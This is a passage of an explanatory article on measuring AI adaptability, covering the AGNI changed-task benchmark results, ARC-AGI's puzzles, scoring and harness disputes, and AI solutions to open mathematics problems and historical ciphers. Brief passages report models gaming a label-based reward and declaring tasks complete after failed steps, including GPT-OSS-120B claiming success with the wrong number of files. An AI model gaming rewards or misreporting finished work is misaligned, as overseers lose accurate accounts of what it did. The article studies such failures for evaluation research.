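The researchers tested the seven models on 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times with the same harness, the software that feeds a model inputs and manages its memory and tools. Average success on the original tasks was 84.1% for Endless Terminals, 63.6% for TB-Lite and 56.2% for Terminal-Bench 2. On the changed tasks it was 53.4%, 37.6% and 39.8%, respectively.

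The table shows results on the Endless Terminals set. The last column is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on original tasks. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
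| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 resemble the nursing candidates A and B, who knew the routine material equally well. GPT-5.4-mini led by 1.8 points on the original tasks, a gap that could be chance, but trailed by 12.8 points on the changed tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. Someone choosing between them based on the original tasks would have picked GPT-5.4-mini, which coped worse with change, or chosen at random.

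Singh and colleagues conclude that skill on the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation, but their results also support a more favorable view of the ordinary test. On TB-Lite, the seven models ranked in the same order on the original and the changed tasks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 on Endless Terminals. Scores on the original tasks separated strong models from weak ones fairly well, as held-out accuracy did for image classifiers, but were much worse at ordering models with similar scores. They also did not predict how far any model's score would fall.

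A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out what a system can do. GPT-5.4-mini has a setting for how much it reasons before each step. Raising it from low to high increased the model's success by 9.1 points on original tasks (85.4% to 94.5%) and by 20.4 points on changed tasks (41.5% to 61.9%). A tester who used the low setting would have missed much of its ability to adapt. But more reasoning did not always help. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at the medium setting (74.7%) and worse at the high one (70.8%).

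### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

To see where attempts went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label every step of each attempt on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. It marked whether the agent had treated something as unexpected, identified the cause, and found a way around it.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
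| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its approach successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 noticed trouble equally often, but Grok-4.20 found the cause much less often. It also repeated an approach that had just failed, or tried a trivial variation of it, in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. When Grok-4.20 got around an obstacle after diagnosing it, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it got around the obstacle without a diagnosis. All seven models showed a difference in this direction, though the problems they diagnosed may also have been easier.

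The labels may be somewhat unfair to Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 could credit a diagnosis only if the agent's visible reasoning or commands supported it, and Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning, so it may have left less evidence of its diagnoses. GPT-5.5 was also judging its own attempts. But repeated commands and missing fixes are visible regardless of what the agent writes, and Grok-4.20 had more of both.

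Another common failure was stopping too early. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of its attempts, compared with 11% for Kimi-2.6. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B had to produce exactly three files from a spreadsheet that repeated its header row in the changed version. It produced four, tried to delete a file that did not exist, saw that there were still four, and declared the task complete.

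### Training on changed tasks

The researchers then tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, to adapt. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each run used a different set of 8,000 tasks, and the runs also differed in a few other details.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
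|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, plus predicting what the computer will print | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| As in the row above, with the model naming the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

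Training on ordinary tasks widened the adaptation gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the share of its success that the model kept after a change stayed at 20%. Here the gap widened mostly because the model had more success to lose, as with the abler person in the invented example. The second method also widened the gap, to 42.4 points, but nearly doubled the share kept. A gap in points can therefore grow while a model becomes better at coping with change, so it should always appear next to the success rates.

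Training the model on changed tasks more than doubled its success on new changed tasks and did not reduce its success on the original ones. Asking it to label each command, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, helped further. Varied practice had a similar benefit for the Dutch pilots, who handled a new combination of failures better after it.

Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. In one version, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after it labeled a step as diagnosis or revision. It then used those labels within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had learned to announce a diagnosis far more often than it made a useful one. Examiners who give marks for visible signs of careful thinking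 run the same risk with people.

All the changes in training and testing came from AGNI, so the model may have learned to handle AGNI's kinds of change rather than change in general. The improvement also hardly carried over to the harder TB-Lite tasks, where success on changed versions rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### How the selection of tasks shapes the gap

The adaptation gap does not measure how often agents fail in real use, because every changed task breaks something that a known solution relied on, whereas most changes to real software break nothing the agent needs. If one task in twenty contained such a change, GPT-5.4-mini's overall success rate would fall by about 1.6 points, not 32.6. The three sets also balance easy, medium and hard changes, regardless of how often each occurs in practice. A language model rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur,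 but that rating does not measure how common they are.

The selection also leaves out the hardest changes, because AGNI keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once in eight attempts. It discards any change that no current model could handle, since the task cannot be told apart from an impossible one. A change like the total hydraulic failure that the crew of Flight 232 faced would be discarded. Each task also contains a single change and ends after 32 rounds of commands, while a real project may involve several changes over days.

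Using GPT-5.5 as the solver both hurts and helps it in the comparison between models. The changes break assumptions it made, but they are also changes it can overcome. Singh and colleagues checked whether the changes mattered to the other models. Between 90.7% and 99.0% of attempts ran into the changed part of the environment, and at most 2.7% of successful attempts avoided it, so the changes did not affect only GPT-5.5.

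The reversal between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 needs more caution than the researchers give it. They sorted changes into easy, medium and hard using the success rates of GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model. If few changes in the original pool badly hurt GPT-5.4-mini's performance, balancing the set across these levels would have overrepresented those changes and made GPT-5.4-mini look worse than models not used in the sorting. This could not explain the other reversal, in which GPT-OSS-120B led Grok-4.20 on the original tasks but trailed it on the changed ones, because neither was used to select the tasks.

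Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, and they may have smaller gaps. Because AGNI generates its tasks automatically, testers can rerun it with a newer model as the solver, which would allow harder changes. They could also start from successful attempts by the model they want to certify, so that each change is new to that model. Exam boards can rarely do this, since they would have to watch each person work before writing the questions.

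## ARC-AGI: a test series made of unfamiliar puzzles

AGNI makes a familiar task unfamiliar by breaking a method that has already worked. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead uses puzzles meant to be new to every candidate. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published it in 2019. It grew into ARC-AGI, a series of tests named after artificial general intelligence, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

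### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a known task shows little about a machine's intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could use the same ability to learn other things. A program can play well without any such ability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but the methods behind it were useful only for similar board games.

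Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill without much ability to generalize, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying ever more training data. His extreme case is a table that stores a good response to each situation it has met and, in a new situation, reuses the response from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well while hardly generalizing at all. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players. Within days of the public getting to play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win.

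Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, across some range of tasks. If two programs reach the same level at a new game, one after 1,000 rounds of practice and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, provided they started with the same knowledge. In much simplified form, his formula gives a system credit for each task it masters according to

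generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalization difficulty is how far the task lies from what the system has already met. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, which nobody can calculate in general. The formula can't score a real system, but it does show a test designer what to control.

What the developers knew also matters. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests, but Evans had worked out the method himself and the program only applied it. Chollet therefore counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before. Human intelligence tests rest on the assumption that candidates have not practiced, which is hard to enforce for machines.

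Chollet agrees that a test of skill is the right test for a system that will only ever do one task exactly as specified, such as playing chess. His objection applies to systems that must deal with situations their makers did not plan for. A license also gives the least assurance of competence in such situations.

### Colored grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, as the 2019 set is now called, shows a few pairs of colored grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, the black cells enclosed by the lines have turned yellow, but cells inside a loop with a gap stay black. The solver has to notice, without being told, that enclosure matters.

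The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so language and schooling should not help. Each puzzle has its own rule. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 800 are public and 200 are in private test sets, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Most approaches failed on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and larger language models barely helped. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that developers could have reached 49% in 2020 by having a computer try huge numbers of simple rules. Nearly half the puzzles therefore did not require the ability that the test was meant to measure. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 87.5%. Other benchmarks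 had not shown so clearly that AI capabilities had changed.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

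The foundation does not believe that these gains came from adaptability alone. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could train for the tests without seeing a private puzzle. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, and checks the answers automatically. The developer then trains the model on its successful reasoning and repeats the process, which can produce millions of practice puzzles. As evidence that something like this happened, the paper cites a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't mention ARC-AGI or specify which color each number stood for, yet the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much that material contributed to its score, since the color code is available on public web pages about the test.

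### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

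The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game labeled cd82, in which one action rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the goal is to reproduce a small picture in the top left corner, and that the container must face the right way before the paint is poured.

The designers protected the novelty of the games in several ways:

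- The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".
- Each game has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a practical check, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, the games were probably too similar.
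- Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing models that run on their developers' servers, and 55 are fully private, for competitions. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones.
- Ten members of the public tried each candidate game in San Francisco, without instructions. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

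The last rule is why people are often said to be able to solve 100% of the games. The figure means that someone has solved each game, not that an ordinary person solves them all. Up to eight of the ten players may have failed a game, though six or more finished many of them.

### Counting moves

Chollet's definition calls for a measure of efficiency, so the score depends on how many actions a system needs the first time it meets a game. For each level, it is

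level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 30 gets 11%. The human baseline is the upper median among the people who finished the level, for example the third best of five. A system gets extra credit for beating that baseline, but only up to the limit of 1.15, and a game's total cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. The table shows an invented system in a game with five levels.

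| Level | Share of the game's score | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 36.7 |

The square is meant to penalize blind searching, but it makes scores hard to interpret. A system nearly as good as a person, which finished every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline, would score about 63%. A system with real gaps, which matched the baseline exactly on the levels it finished but failed about a third of the later ones, would get the same score.

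Scoring was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was then the second best of the ten players and that beating it earned nothing extra. It argued that people and machines were not scored on the same scale. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the upper-median player 14, a system that took 20 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one. The objection still holds in part, because even the new baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on the level.

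Another objection is that the score counts only actions, so a system can think for as long as its developer will pay for without lowering its score. The foundation chose this deliberately because it wanted a single measure for both people and machines. But their costs differ greatly. The San Francisco players received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 per game. The best run in September with the foundation's own setup cost $26,098 for the semi-private set, or about $475 per game.

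### From under 1% to 62.7%

In the foundation's paper, the first models scored between 0.1% (Grok-4.20) and 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). A system that finished only the first level of each game, using twice as many actions as people did, would have scored about 1.7%. So the leading models mostly failed even the introductory levels, or took many more actions than people to finish them.

The foundation then read 160 runs by the next models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (0.18%), to find out why. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth move and the one that poured paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result, an example of the Einstellung effect.

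In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, slightly more than a system would get by matching people on the first level of each game and then stopping. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result both scandalously good and scandalously bad, because it was about 20 times GPT-5.5's score but still far below human performance. He added that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 soon scored 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

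On September 3 ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's own "Standard" harness. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used that to plan. The announcement also gave a second score, 99.9%.

### One model, two scores

The second score came from a different harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes from one turn to the next, which is a little like handing a chess game to a stranger after every move, along with your notes. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, the developer's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the software summarizes the older parts, which developers call compaction.

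| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". There would be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain may come from the model remembering what it had seen and done.

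The dispute had begun over the summer with Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI ran the model itself, with retained reasoning and compaction, and reported 38.3%. That score would have put Sol ahead of Opus 5. OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model apart from its technical setup. If OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the private ones, its figure would not be comparable with the official scores.

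At launch, the foundation had said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, because a truly general system should not need special help with a new task. It supported this position by testing a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with access to three public games. The harness let a model search its record of past moves by writing code, and the foundation tried it on the rest of the public set. Opus 4.6 went from 0% without the harness to 97.1% with it on a variant of one game, but scored 0% either way on another.

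Both games seem to have been new to the harness's builders, because neither is among the three that the paper lists as the ones the Duke researchers had. The Decoder described the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar, and the foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. If both games were new, the harness carried over to one and failed on the other, which is weaker evidence against harnesses than it first appears. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could read the game's screen and use its controls, at least in the game it solved.

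In reply to OpenAI, Chollet said that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. General-purpose settings are fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He accepted that differences between developers' settings create a "potential parity issue", but thought it tolerable if the settings and costs were published. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put Sol at a disadvantage. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, official results now come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter.

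Chollet's line is sensible, but it leaves two scores to choose from, and people have mixed them up. The comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin complains, those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. For a credentialing test, the more useful score is the one from the harness the customer will use. An approval based on the 99.9% score would not cover a product that discards the model's memory after every step.

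### The results of December 4

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports them along with the latest scores of commercial models on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they can no longer be used to rank the models. With the Standard harness, the models are more than 30 points apart, but the differences may partly reflect how well each one writes notes to itself.

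Competition entrants had to submit open-source systems that run without an internet connection. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, a score nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Chen came second, 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and 11.86 points ahead of a team from Nvidia, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for papers with a system that lets a model use code to search the complete history of its game. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness.

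### Adaptability or practice

It took AI systems about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Models may have become much better at handling unfamiliar problems, or their developers may have trained them on similar games.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. The scored games were private and deliberately different from the public ones, so a model could not have memorized them. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is hard to do without understanding a game quickly. The foundation also attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, after seeing it translate games into algebra and write its own equations for reflections.

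The main evidence that Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect training on similar games comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

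Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes. Commercial models are general-purpose, but for official tests the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the developers' servers, which carries a small risk that the games leak. Competition systems are officially tested without releasing the fully private games, but their makers built them specifically for ARC-AGI. Results from a general-purpose system that had never encountered the format, playing games that nobody else had seen, would be better evidence than either.

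### How a novelty test wears out

The unfamiliar questions on a licensing exam become familiar when candidates steal them or schools start teaching them. ARC-AGI lost its novelty without either happening, because its published format was enough to make the puzzles familiar. ARC Prize (2026) correctly says that the hidden games "can't be memorized", but a developer who can produce any number of similar games does not need to memorize them.

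How long this takes depends on how many kinds of puzzle there are. If each puzzle combines three mechanics out of a possible 20, there are 1,140 combinations, and a developer who generates a million practice puzzles will cover each one almost 900 times on average. With 200 mechanics there are about 1.3 million combinations, and a typical one would come up once or not at all. ARC-AGI-3's designers could not simply add more mechanics, because every game has to be solvable by untrained people in about 20 minutes, using only core knowledge. These conditions make the comparison with people fair, but they also limit how varied the games can be.

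A novelty test can still measure skill after its puzzles have become familiar. A system that scores 90% on ARC-AGI-2 can solve that kind of puzzle, which no system could do in 2024, but its score is no longer good evidence that it can solve other unfamiliar problems. *PotARCin* (2026) offers a way to recover some of that evidence from the old puzzles. It tests whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can also reuse the rule in closely related applications, to check that the model has learned the rule and not only the right answer.

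### What the low scores showed

The scores below 1% that AI systems received in the spring of 2026 showed a real weakness, but they did not prove that the systems could not cope with unfamiliar situations. Models could identify what each button did and still fail to form a plan, and no choice of harness explains why one model misidentified its game as Breakout. The weakness was also out of proportion to the models' other abilities. OpenAI said that Sol, which scored 7.8%, had carried out the later stages of training a smaller model on its own.

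But a low score doesn't establish the limit of what a system can do. If OpenAI's figure for Sol is comparable with the official one, Sol's official score was missing about four-fifths of the points the model could earn. This latent capability appeared once the software let the model retain its own reasoning. Elicitation doesn't explain the rest of the gap with Astra, since Sol was still more than 60 points behind with its best settings. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the models that scored below 1% at launch, so we don't know how much they could have done.

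At first, even systems with no language ability did better than the leading language models. In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a trial competition with three hidden games. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and then searched for a solution, scored 12.58%. That figure can't be compared directly with the launch scores because the final version used different games and scoring. Still, the language models' early scores were not the limit of what AI could do on such games, since another method already worked better.

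According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are meant to target what the organizers call the "invention gap" by requiring solvers to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

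## Unsolved problems as tests of AI systems

The exams discussed so far all needed problems with known solutions. ARC-AGI-3 kept a game only if people had finished it, and AGNI discarded any changed task that its own solver never completed. An examiner who sets an unsolved problem has no correct answer to compare responses with, and may not know whether one exists. Ordinary exams therefore leave out unsolved problems, which are the most novel questions.

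Some unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works, without knowing how somebody found it. The research institute Epoch AI has collected open mathematics problems of this kind, with computer programs to check proposed answers.

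### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points using formulas that only add, subtract and multiply. In three dimensions, such a map takes in three numbers and gives back three. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the small region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby points land in different places, so the map is reversible close to that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere is reversible as a whole, so no two points land in the same place. The idea goes back to the Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus in 1884, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

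On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false. Alpöge had used the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports, and posted a map that turns a point (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Half of the check takes only arithmetic. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the map's three outputs are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible. The other half, showing that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, takes some algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,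 confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder, and Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With formulas of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), all of which must cancel. Three such formulas have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

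Mathematicians have since found a reason for the cancellation, which Tao explains by multiplying polynomials. A cubic with three different roots is the product of a linear factor, which has one of the roots, and a quadratic factor, which has the other two. If we know roughly where the linear factor's root is, we can tell which of the three it is, so multiplication is reversible close to any such pair of factors. But if we know only the cubic, any of its roots could belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs give the same cubic. Surprisingly, after two restrictions, the set of all such pairs can be relabeled as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

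In First Proof, a project that began in February 2026, mathematicians test AI systems on research questions whose answers they have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the best of four systems had passed six of ten questions. The human proofs were at most eight pages long, and most had taken between a few hours and a few months. Judging by these results, most people would have expected AI to help with the smaller steps of research, and few would have predicted that it would settle a question from 1884.

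The one clue in the June results was that Problem 7, the only problem all four systems solved, had a counterexample as its answer. However, the people who wrote the problem had found their own counterexample within a few hours, and Fable was not tested.

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Alpöge. The suggestion mattered because AI is much more useful on questions that a single short formula could settle. The published credits do not show how much Alpöge guided the model after asking the question.

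### Ciphers that confirm their own solution

The solution to a coded message can also be checked against the message itself, if the message is long enough. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, August 2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to solve an unsolved cipher of its choice. The model chose two lines of 32 numbers that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart printed in 1653, directly after a list of 32 numbered paragraphs about his wishes. It solved the cipher in 44 minutes. The first number in a line gives the position of a word in the first paragraph, the second number a word in the second paragraph, and so on. The first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

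The rule has no adjustable parts, so a coincidence is practically impossible. The same idea, applied to pages instead of paragraphs, solved all but nine letters of a longer Urquhart cipher with 285 numbers.

From mid-September, amateurs used the newest general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports that they have cracked most of the unsolved ciphers on a list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer. In one case, Carter Church, an AI engineer who had never tried to break a historical cipher, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan of an 1809 letter. The letter, written on Napoleon's orders, told one of his generals where the other French and allied troops were.

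According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the letter contains about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and common letters of the alphabet have several signs each. Astra transcribed the scan, searched the web and found a table by the historian Daniel Tant that gave the meanings of 33 signs, covering about a third of the letter. Nobody had linked the table to this letter before. Astra then worked out the other signs using a computer program.

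Church told Live Science that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing a coherent message, and a rough calculation supports this. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, there would be 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys. By a standard estimate from Claude Shannon's theory of ciphers, a wrong key is then unlikely to give readable text if the message is longer than about 230 signs, and this one is more than five times that length. The decoded letter also matches Napoleon's surviving instructions for what it should contain. A short message with many different signs can have several readable solutions, so Jaff told Fable to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

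This would have been hard to predict from earlier results. In February 2026 Tomokiyo posted on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), a puzzle from a Japanese television series. The solver factors a very large number into primes and reads the exponents as letters, which spell "ENIGMA". Tomokiyo noted that AI had failed to solve it, but did not say which system was used or what instructions it was given. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* found that GPT-5.2 could handle most steps in reading coded postcards, but the postcards typically used simple ciphers in which one sign replaces one letter. Jaff had also spent months asking other leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success.

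The people involved supplied little knowledge of codes, but Church and Jaff both chose the kind of problem carefully, which improved the odds. Church found a suitable letter, spent a few evenings on it and asked Tomokiyo to check the result. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) notes that the widely quoted six hours was only the model's running time. Jaff encouraged Fable to look up its own successes in mathematics and steered it away from the most heavily studied ciphers.

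These ciphers may also have been easier than their age suggests. Church said that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers go unstudied. Jaff thinks that other leading models could have solved Urquhart's cipher too, and that Fable's main strength was noticing how tractable it was. A problem can remain unsolved for centuries because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried, and an examiner who uses it as a test usually doesn't know which. Tomokiyo told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some tough ciphers may remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them.

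### Counting the failures

People announce the ciphers and conjectures that AI solves, but rarely the ones it fails to solve. A list of successes therefore shows what is possible but not how often attempts succeed. To estimate the success rate, researchers need a set of problems chosen in advance and a record of every outcome.

| Test | Problems | Successes | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 (public models) | 10 | 2 | Expert review |
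| First Proof, June 2026 (four systems) | 10 | 7 by at least one system, 6 by the best | Two or three referees per solution |
| First Proof, October 2026 (five systems) | 10 | 10 by at least one system, 9 by the best | About 30 referees in all |
| Google DeepMind on Erdős problems, early 2026 | 700 | 13, of which 5 seemed new | AI screening, then experts |
| OpenAI on open problems, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 were full solutions | Complete computer-checked proofs for 42% |

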